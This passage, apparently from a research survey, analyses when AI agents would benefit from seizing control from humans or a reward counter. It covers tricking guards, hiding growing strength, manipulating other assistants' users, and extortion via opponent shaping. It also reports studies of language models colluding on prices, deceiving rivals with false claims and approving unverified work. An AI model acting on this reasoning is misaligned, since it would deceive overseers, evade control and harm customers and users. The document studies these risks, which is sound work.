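The first term on the right is the value of working undisturbed after the takeover, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the terms are 99r and about 50r. The AI should therefore take control if it would give up less than about 49 steps' reward to do so. Saklakov adds that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, peace is unstable, because rational humans would anticipate a confrontation and shut the AI down first.

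Potapov argues that an AI has a third option besides submitting or fighting. It could cooperate with people while it built an industrial base away from Earth, for instance on Mars, over decades or a century. At first it would depend on Earth for precision parts and tools, so it would lose more from a conflict (a higher C) and gain more from cooperation (a higher r). As it became more self-sufficient, its risk of shutdown (s) would fall. If s fell from 1% to 0.1% in Saklakov's formula, the AI would gain by taking control only if it lost less than about 8 steps' reward in doing so.

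Potapov's argument is qualitative, and the reply to Tipler also applies to it, because Earth's resources would still have value to an AI with access to Mars. The peace also has a drawback for humans: the AI's motive to fight weakens because they are losing the ability to switch it off. Potapov accepts that this wouldn't make the AI benevolent, and that its later treatment of people would depend on its goals and the institutions around it.

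The more immediate difficulty is that an AI building an independent industrial base is a rising power. Humans would have the most reason to stop it while it still needed parts from them, just as the declining side in Fearon's model has the most reason to attack early. Potapov acknowledges that humans might be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI might be unable to prove that it wouldn't take over if it had the chance. The hope is that if both sides recognize the AI's interest in early cooperation, humans will see less need to strike first.

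### Agents strong enough to win

Deals between agents are less reassuring when one agent could overpower the others. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility could do no better than to have such power, whatever its goals. Real agents won't achieve it, but small changes in what an agent can bring about make only small differences to how well it can do, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects most such agents to be tempted by near-absolute power if they have a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it.

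Trade and deterrence can create these two exceptions. They are more likely to succeed in what Tarsney calls a multipolar world, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything like absolute power and trying to get it is risky. Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what agents will do there. Having several strong agents doesn't guarantee such a world, since they might cooperate at everyone else's expense.

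The bargaining model still predicts a deal between very unequal agents, but the deal may leave the weaker one with very little. Suppose agent 1 would win a fight over 100 processor hours 99% of the time, and would lose the equivalent of only 1 hour by fighting. It won't accept less than 98 hours. Agent 2 may well prefer 2 hours to a fight it would almost certainly lose, so they can avoid violence. But agent 1 still ends up controlling almost everything, and gaining that control by threat is hardly different from seizing it.

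A stronger agent also needs a larger reward to keep cooperating. If seizing the counter reduced the invented agent's reward by 1 instead of 3, seizing would be worth 15 − 1 = 14, more than the 13 it gets from the partnership. The partner would have to raise the agent's reward above 1.4 per step. If the agent expects the reduction to fall to 1 only after ten steps, it should cooperate until then and seize the counter afterwards. During those ten steps, it behaves like an agent that intends to cooperate permanently. A partner that foresees the change has a reason to end the arrangement early, which gives the agent a reason to hide how fast it is growing stronger.

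## Do agents turn to manipulating each other instead?

A guard who reliably blocks the reward counter removes the agent's incentive to seize it, but the agent can try to manipulate the guard. Suppose the invented agent can give up 1 unit of reward to trick the guard into standing aside. Seizing the counter then yields 15 − 3 − 1 = 11, again more than the 10 it earns from its task. The agent would give up as much as 2 for a trick that always worked.

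Less reliable tricks may also be worth trying. If the agent has to go ahead without knowing whether it fooled the guard, the trick must work more than 14 times in 15. But if the agent can check that the guard has gone before giving up the other 3, and can return to its task if the guard is still there, the trick only has to work slightly more than half the time. The agent can also gain by manipulating a partner. In the partnership from the previous section, honest work was worth 13. If giving up 1 to manipulate the partner keeps it cooperating after the seizure, seizing is worth 18 − 3 − 1 = 14.

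### Manipulating another assistant's human

Some AI assistants infer their reward function from what a person says and does. Researchers already knew that such an assistant might manipulate its own user. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, add that it might also manipulate a rival assistant's user so that the rival learns a different reward function.

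Their example has two teams, each with a human and an assistant, and two types of vaccine. A human who puts weight θ on type 1 values a stock of vaccines at θ × (number of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (number of type 2). The assistants can make 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. For a human with θ = 0.6, 90 of type 1 are worth 54 and the mixture is worth 50. The mixture is best only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

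The assistants don't know θ, so they rely on each human to say which type is better. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the threatened human's best response is to give in and withhold honest feedback. The threat changes what that human's own assistant learns to make.

In slides for an earlier talk with almost the same title, Ward (2021) states a condition for this using causal influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues used for a single agent. The diagram must contain two paths of arrows. One runs from the manipulating assistant's decision to the other human's decision, then to the other assistant's decision, and then to the manipulator's own reward. The other runs from the manipulator's decision to the other team's reward.

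As before, the paths show only that an incentive is possible. They don't show whether the other team gains or loses, so a threat and a favour can have the same diagram. In a forum post summarizing the 2022 paper, Ward (2022) calls an incentive to influence another agent's action "manipulation" if the influence leaves that agent worse off and "cooperation" if it leaves the agent better off.

The proposed remedy is to have the assistants assume that people's values are similar. Suppose they assume that the two humans' weights differ by less than 1/18. If the humans name different types, one weight must be just above 1/2 and the other just below it. Both then lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so the mixture is best for everyone. The first assistant can now learn something about its own human from the other human's honest answer, and a threat would destroy that information.

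This remedy works only while the assistant still has something to learn. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the assistant would eventually become as certain as it could be about its reward and then start manipulating. Ward had already listed this problem, and also noted that the assumption may be false, that influence may be more valuable than information, and that an assistant that wants information might interrogate the other human to get it. Ward replied to Shah that he was "not sure" about endorsing the remedy, but thought assumptions like this were the right type of solution.

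The post also proves that manipulation can make feedback worthless. If a manipulator could make a person behave in any way, and its choice doesn't depend on what that person wants, the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. The manipulator doesn't have to act for this to be a problem, because an assistant that can't rule out manipulation has the same difficulty interpreting the person's behaviour.

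### Shaping how another agent learns

An agent can also influence another learner without going through a human. In opponent shaping, it chooses its actions for their effect on what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for doing this.

Their main test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

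An invented simplification shows how LOLA works. The shaper never cooperates after a defection, and it cooperates after a fraction x of the other player's cooperative moves. The other player cooperates in a fraction c of all rounds. In the long run, the shaper's average reward V₁ and the other's average reward V₂ are

V₁ = −2 + (2 − x)c

V₂ = −2 + (2x − 1)c

A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and moves its policy in whatever direction raises its own reward. For the shaper, the slope of V₁ with respect to x is −c, so returning favours lowers its reward, and a naive learner in its place would stop. When two naive learners play the full game, they usually end up defecting.

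LOLA instead asks what its reward will be after the other player has taken one learning step:

1. The other player, assumed to be naive, will change c by η × (slope of V₂ with respect to c), where η is its step size. Here that is η(2x − 1).
2. Each unit of change in c is worth 2 − x to the shaper.
3. Raising x by one unit raises the other player's slope by 2, because cooperating now earns more cooperation in return.
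4. LOLA multiplies these effects and adds the product, 2η(2 − x), to the ordinary slope of −c.

The added term is positive, so the shaper, unlike the naive learner, has a reason to reciprocate. Once x is above 1/2, the other player gains by cooperating.

| Share of cooperation the shaper returns | Other player's best reply | Shaper's reward | Other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defect | −2 | −2 |
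| 60% | Cooperate | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| 75% | Cooperate | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| All | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |

The last row is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. The two middle rows are extortion, in which the other player does better than under mutual defection but the shaper takes most of the gain. At 60%, the shaper's gain over −2 is seven times the other's, however often the other cooperates. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a fixed strategy can enforce a relationship like this.

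The same added term can lead to either result. If η is 0.5, the two terms balance at x = 1, which is tit-for-tat, once the other player always cooperates. If η is 0.4, the shaper first raises x to teach the other player to cooperate, then cuts it back to 0.75. The added term uses the other player's reward only to steer what that player learns, so it doesn't favour a fair split.

Unlike a naive learner, another shaper can resist extortion. Two players that each return only 60% of the other's cooperation drift into mutual defection, so each gains by getting the other to return more. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while two naive learners averaged −1.98. Replacing one LOLA learner with a more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA left both players slightly worse off.

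But each LOLA learner still treated the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because the agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some of LOLA's failures to the same behavior, with agents acting on the assumption that their opponents will comply.

### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to model the other agent's learning. Its method, M-FOS, treats each whole episode of the game as one move in a larger game. The shaping agent picks a policy, the other agent learns from the episode, and the shaping agent picks again. The shaping agent trains on its total reward over many such moves, so it can accept a loss now to change what the other agent does much later.

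M-FOS learned Press and Dyson's extortion strategy by itself when playing against naive learners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes this among its anecdotes of surprising behaviour. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against naive learners at first and then increasingly against each other, and those agents learned to cooperate.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found the same progression without any special shaping method. They used sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, and trained each one only to increase its own reward. Such a model can adapt to an opponent within a single 100-round game, using only the moves so far.

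To study the process in stages, the experimenters first trained a model against many simple fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent and play the best reply. They then froze that model and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting models against each other, and both became more cooperative. The first model was exploitable because it could adapt to its opponent, and the same ability made the two extorters responsive to each other.

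Cooperation depended on the mixture of opponents. The networks ended up defecting when the experimenters told them whom they were facing or trained them only against each other. The networks were small and the game was simple, but language models also adapt to what they read, so they could have the same vulnerability.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and used training to discover the learning rule itself. The resulting rule uses only the agent's own experience, with no access to the opponent's policy or rewards. By the end of 50 matches against a naive learner, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent using the rule in 16.4%. When the experimenters replayed the matches with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.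 The cooperation that the agent exploited therefore came from the way its policy changed over time.

Against a copy of itself, the same rule reached 99.8% mutual cooperation. But whenever two copies met in training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both rewards, so the result is weaker evidence of self-interested cooperation than it seems. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the rule failed to shape any other agent and behaved like an ordinary learner.

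### Language models as targets

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), both the shaper and its target were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The target learned after every 20-round episode, while the shaper learned only after five episodes, so the shaper's training reflected how its moves affected the target's learning.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each earned 1.00, the payoff for mutual defection. The shaper earned 3.96 and left its target with 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep the target cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. This is worse for the target than the kind of extortion Press and Dyson described, which would have left it with at least the payoff for mutual defection. The target would have earned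 more by defecting every time, but its training had led it away from that policy.

The shapers described so far mostly used methods designed for shaping. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reward training can be enough to produce manipulation in conversation. In one of their games, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. The players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who gets the higher value. The players exchange messages before each proposes a split.

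The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain an advantage over the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The reward counted only coins, so the model came up with the false claim on its own. However, training against one unchanging opponent makes such a weakness unusually easy to find, and GPT-OSS-120B might have noticed the error with more time to reason.

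Piche and colleagues also trained models with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that needs little enough compute to use on language models. It encourages actions that help the other player when the agent's own recent results have been good, and discourages them when those results have been bad. New learners trained against the resulting model couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. But the model somewhat exploited players that always cooperated, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. Two of eight training runs also ended in greedy play.

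An agent can target an opponent's beliefs as well as its policy, and *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for doing so. The method could improve behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but the results were more fragile in games where players have hidden roles.

### Agents that pay each other

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let each agent directly increase another agent's reward, at a penalty to itself. The giver waits until the recipient has learned from the extra reward, measures how its own reward from the game has changed, and adjusts how much it gives. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this poorly because the benefit to the giver usually arrives several episodes later.

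In their Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners never managed this reliably. Agents with the payment method came close to the best possible total of 9, with one paying the other to pull the lever. They divided the work in a similar way in a game about cleaning a river and picking apples. *D3C* (2020) found that ordinary learners also did well in the same simplified version of the river game, and so questions how much that result shows.

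When only one player in the prisoner's dilemma could pay, it paid the other to cooperate and then defected. Recipients in Yang and colleagues' experiments couldn't refuse payments. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might misuse payments to exploit others, and suggest connecting the problem with research on reward tampering. The connection is close, since the payer changes another agent's reward to change its behavior.

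In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Chelărescu (2021) tested what happens when agents can give each other rewards as incentives. The thesis measures exploitation as how much less total reward an agent gets, including incentives, than it would have earned by learning independently. With the door's reward cut to 1.1, independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With incentives, one agent learned to pull the lever and the other collected the door's reward. The incentives then stopped, but the first agent kept pulling the lever at a loss.

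Adding an action that rejects payments ended both the exploitation and the collaboration, and both agents went back to staying put. However, in this version of the game, pulling the lever costs 1 and the door gives 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 benefits both agents. They might find a fair price more easily if they had more to share.

The agent that pays can also end up worse off. In the river game, Chelărescu found that the apple picker paid so much for cleaning that it ended with −60, while the cleaner earned 100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. When the apple picker tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

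### When influence is exploitation

Chelărescu's measure distinguishes exploitation from an unequal share. A naive learner paired with a LOLA learner earned less than its partner (−1.54 to −1.28), but two naive learners earned −1.99 each, so being shaped left it better off. By contrast, the Gemma target that fell from 1.00 to 0.10 was exploited by any reasonable standard.

The payoffs largely determine which of these happens. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same method in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by both hunting a stag but often settle for hares. Shaping raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game with no joint gain available, the shaper won 0.99 per round and its target lost 0.99. When they changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, it led its target to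 cooperate and cooperated in return, and the target earned 2.86. Where the payoffs allow both outcomes, the result depends on whether the target can resist, as another shaper can but a naive learner can't.

The human's outcome has to be compared with what would have happened without the threat. In the vaccine game, the threatened human does better by giving in than by letting the assistant destroy the vaccines, but would have done better still if nobody had made the threat. A comparison that starts after the threat makes giving in look like a gain.

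The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the invented agent gives the guard 1 to stand aside instead of spending 1 on a trick, seizing the counter is still worth 11. The guard gains overall if it loses less than 1 by standing aside. Neither agent has exploited the other, and whoever wanted the task done bears the loss.

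## Can agents undo the effect of competition by cooperating?

In the invented example, an agent with a reliable partner earns 13 from honest work and only 12 from seizing the reward counter alone. The partner has a counter too. If the two agents can seize both counters in a single attempt and split the total loss of 3, each gets 15 − 1.5 = 13.5, so both earn more by seizing the counters than by working honestly.

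The agents gain from cooperating only because they share the loss. If each counter needed its own attempt, each agent would lose the full 3 and end up with 12. If one attempt opened three counters, three agents would split the loss and get 14 each.

An agent also has to trust its partner to join in. If it gives up its 1.5 and the partner doesn't, the attempt fails and it goes back to honest work with 13 − 1.5 = 11.5. It should take part only if it is more than 75% sure of the partner. Once each expects the other to take part, neither gains by backing out, so a short exchange of messages might be enough to arrange the seizure. Other agreements are harder to keep, because each agent would do best by breaking them while the other kept them.

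### When collusion lasts

Suppose two agents that should be competing agree to cooperate at a third party's expense. Each gets a payoff of 3 per period if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they meet only once, both should break the agreement.

If they meet indefinitely, each can threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single betrayal. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth

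keeping the agreement: 3/(1 − γ)

cheating: 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means that γ must be at least 0.5. At 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, cheating is better, by 5.67 to 5. For other payoffs, the condition is

γ ≥ (cheating payoff − collusive payoff)/(cheating payoff − competitive payoff)

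Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove this for two sellers that choose between a high price and a competitive one. Both sellers must meet the condition, so the less patient one determines whether collusion can last. They also analyze the case where a seller detects cheating only some of the time. With the payoffs above and a detection probability of ρ, the required discount factor is 1/(1 + ρ). It rises to 0.67 if sellers detect half of all cheating, and to 0.91 if they detect a tenth of it, which is too high for the invented agent.

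The threat also works only if the interaction has no known last period. If both agents know which period is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Since they will both cheat then anyway, the threat can't deter cheating in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collusion, because permanent competition is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory of repeated games identifies which outcomes could last, but not which one a particular learning process will reach.

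### Collusion under zero-sum scoring

Zero-sum scoring, which pays each forecaster for the difference between its score and its rivals', makes collusion unusually hard to sustain. In the earlier example, two forecasters both underrated action 1 so that the decision-maker would take action 2. Each expects 0 from this, while one that switches to the truth expects 0.22 in that round. Once both are honest, each expects 0 again. The required discount factor is therefore

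(0.22 − 0)/(0.22 − 0) = 1

which is out of reach, because every discount factor is below 1. A harsher punishment wouldn't help, because an honest forecaster that knows the true odds never expects less than 0.

The forecasters also cannot raise their total score by all working together, because it is always zero. They can profit from colluding only through a reward outside the score. Suppose a supplier benefits from action 2 and pays each forecaster an amount b whenever the decision-maker takes it. Colluding is now worth b per round, and the discount factor needed to sustain it falls to 1 − b/0.22. If the forecasters have a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 0.022 is enough, which is a tenth of what each could gain by cheating. A payment above 0.22 would work even if they met only once.

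Later rewards could have the same effect as a payment. If action 2 gives all the forecasters more computing power, or makes the decision-maker more likely to keep using them, they all gain from it, whatever their scores.

Copies of one model may collude even more easily. If they care only about a shared goal for the outcome, they can ignore their scores and choose forecasts for their effect on the world. A copy that expects its twin to make the same forecast also expects to score 0 whether that forecast is true or false, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. This problem didn't appear when Hudson trained small networks against copies of themselves. But each training update treated the copy's forecast as fixed, so the network learned as though it could beat its copy by being more accurate.

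Hudson considers groups of forecasters that change their reports together and finds that such groups can make the scoring work better. Suppose action 1 has an 80% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 70% chance. Three forecasters all report 10% for action 1 and the true 70% for action 2. The decision-maker averages the reports and takes action 2. One forecaster can't change that even by reporting 100% for action 1 and 0% for action 2, because the averages would be 40% and 47%. But if two of them report the true 80% for action 1 and only 10% for action 2, the averages become 57% and 30%. The decision-maker then takes action 1, and each of the two expects to gain 0.68 points from the third.

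Hudson calls a set of reports a strong equilibrium if no group can change its reports so that at least one member gains and none loses. In every strong equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action. Forecasters who care only about their scores therefore can't undo the effect of competition by cooperating. The definition leaves out payments, later rewards and shared goals, so the result doesn't cover forecasters who are influenced by them.

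### What firms gain by colluding

Firms can profit from collusion without an outside payment, because the money comes from their customers. The two competing banks described earlier had no performative power on their own, but if they agree on a stricter requirement, applicants can't avoid it by switching banks, and the banks together regain a monopolist's influence.

The agreement is harder to keep when more firms take part. Suppose n firms share a monopoly profit equally, a firm that undercuts the others takes nearly all of it for one period, and competition then reduces every firm's profit to zero. Keeping the agreement requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Firms with a common owner might not need to threaten each other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave the effect of mergers and common ownership on performative power to future work.

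### Pricing algorithms before language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time, rather than forever as in grim trigger, and then gradually returned to high prices. The result also held when the sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers varied.

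Economists still disagree about what such results mean. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work suggesting that some of the apparent collusion arises because the programs try too few prices to discover that undercutting is profitable. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven standard learning algorithms other than Q-learning, pairing them in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended up at competitive prices.

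Lee cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. They found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits collusion better than it fits the idea that the software finds more profitable prices for whoever uses it.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need millions of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each copy received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn, but the copies couldn't exchange messages. The researchers told them to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

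The experimenters ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The firms' profits came close to a monopoly's when the instructions repeated the importance of profit. Prices and profits were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the markets to an earlier period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, though these cuts faded over several periods. In a later version of the paper, prices still rose above the competitive level with GPT-5.2.

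Lee tested markets with four sellers and with models from different developers, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. Lee measured collusion by how far profit per firm rose from the competitive level of 0.08 towards the monopoly level of 0.20. When all four sellers used the same model, profits rose 79% of the way for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT firms' profits did not rise above the competitive level, because they priced above the monopoly level and lost customers. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

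In the mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Prices stayed high even though punishment was much weaker than grim trigger.

In all these experiments, the agents were told to maximize profit and were not told to compete. They did their task at the customers' expense. The results show that models can settle on a mutually profitable price without an explicit agreement, but they are weaker evidence that models would jointly seize something their instructions forbid them to take.

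Models that can talk to each other also make explicit agreements. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction, although the only goal in their instructions was profit. In one message, an agent proposed that every seller ask for 63 in the next round.

Andon Labs runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The bottles cost $1.50 each, so it gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut its rivals.

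Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke the most truces, 11, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times over four games and rejected it every time. It faced different rivals from Opus 5, but the simulation still rewarded profit, so the incentive alone doesn't determine whether a model colludes.

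### What makes collusion harder

Keppo and colleagues tested several obstacles separately, using an open model from DeepSeek. They ran ten markets of up to 1,000 periods for each combination of sellers. They told "patient" sellers to value future profits, with a discount factor of 0.95, and "impatient" sellers to care only about the current period.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
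|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two, one without the other's price history | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

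Impatience and poor information both lowered prices, as the theory predicts. The grim-trigger condition also implies that collusion should end completely when a seller has no patience, but in that case prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. The condition predicts the direction of these effects better than their size.

Bichler and colleagues also found that collusion depends on what information sellers have and how they set prices. Models that were given the full history of rivals' prices and set a price every period could keep prices high. Other models received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range from which their prices were picked at random. Their prices moved towards competitive levels. Because these set-ups differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding rivals' prices.

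Adding sellers hinders cooperation less than the table suggests. The table measures all its percentages against the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, but that price falls as sellers join the market. Lee calculates that it is $1.33 for four sellers with the same costs and demand. The four-seller price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, which is close to the figure for two sellers. Lee's four Claude firms also kept most of a monopoly's extra profit. With five sellers, however, prices never settled within 1,000 periods.

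Using different kinds of algorithm seems to help prevent collusion, since the language model and the Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. Mixing language models is less reliable. Lee found no significant overall difference in collusion between mixed markets and single-model markets, although markets with one firm from each developer were less collusive than the single-model average. Having two GPT firms among the four was enough to prevent prices from settling. Sharing one model could also make matters worse, because any bias in the model affects every seller that uses it. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case in *LLM Collusion*, where both sellers in a market rely on the same pre-trained model.

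Telling models not to collude may do little to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares such an instruction with enforcement from outside the models, in markets where two firms can profit by each leaving one product to the other. According to Lee's summary of the results, only enforcement reduced collusion.

Collusion may also continue after the reward for it is removed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested pairs of language models that checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, while the reward favoured approving the work anyway. Once a pair had begun to approve unverified work, it often continued after the experimenter announced that the reward had stopped. A penalty made no significant difference. Grim trigger can't explain this, because the agents no longer had a collusive payoff to protect.

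Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but if the reward remained, the new agent started colluding too, even when it was a different model. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, but it often continued when part of the memory was left. Repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible also ended the collusion, and the same agents then rejected deliberately faulty work as reliably as agents that had never colluded.

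## Does rivalry make agents cheat or grab more?

Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of its runs when it works alone and in 15% when a rival is working for the same reward. If nothing else has changed, rivalry has raised its cheating rate by 10 percentage points. But adding a rival usually changes other things too. The agent may be reacting to a shortage if the rival uses up half the supplies, or to a threat if the prompt includes a warning that the loser will be shut down. Experimenters have made agents compete in many ways, but they have seldom tested the same agent alone on the same task.

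### Hide-and-seek and the apple game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building their shelter.

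After 380 million games, the seekers got round this by exploiting a flaw in the simulation that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

The seekers learned to exploit the flaw only after the hiders had blocked the ordinary way in. In the office-job tests described in the introduction, language models working alone also took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was closed, so a closed route may matter more than who closed it. But rivals, unlike a fixed obstacle, keep closing routes as the agent learns them. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, but rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations, not for hiding or seeking, so we can't tell whether a lone agent with a similar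 task would have exploited the physics less.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) studies a game in which agents gather apples and can tag a rival with a beam, which removes it from play for a while. Agents learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce and tagging did more damage, and gentler ones when apples were plentiful. Most of the social dilemmas that arose were prisoner's dilemmas in which aggression was the form of defection.

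A lone agent has nobody to tag, so this kind of aggression has no single-agent baseline. The experiment compares rivals when resources are plentiful and when they are scarce, and shows that scarcity changes how they treat each other.

### Selection among learners

Agents can also compete without interacting. In population-based training, a program trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this selection could lead learners to act on an incentive they would otherwise ignore.

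In one of their tests, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0 so that the agent would care only about its present reward and defect. Cooperation here represents the unwanted behavior of giving up reward now to change the environment and gain later, as a news service might do by making its readers' tastes more predictable.

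Agents trained without selection almost never learned to cooperate, while those in large populations with frequent replacement often did. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but those that happened to cooperate ended up with higher scores, so the program copied them. The comparison is clean because the same learner faced the same task with and without competitors.

However, the incentive also appeared without competition. Krueger and colleagues trained short-sighted Q-learning agents without any selection, and in three of five runs the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to see good rewards when it cooperates and can mistake them for an effect of its current choice.

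The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which removes the cooperator's advantage. In the simple tests, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

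Swapping failed in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and they used the service less if it showed them topics they disliked. Competition through selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with selection caused more of this unwanted change than those trained without it if their accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

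### Competing for an audience

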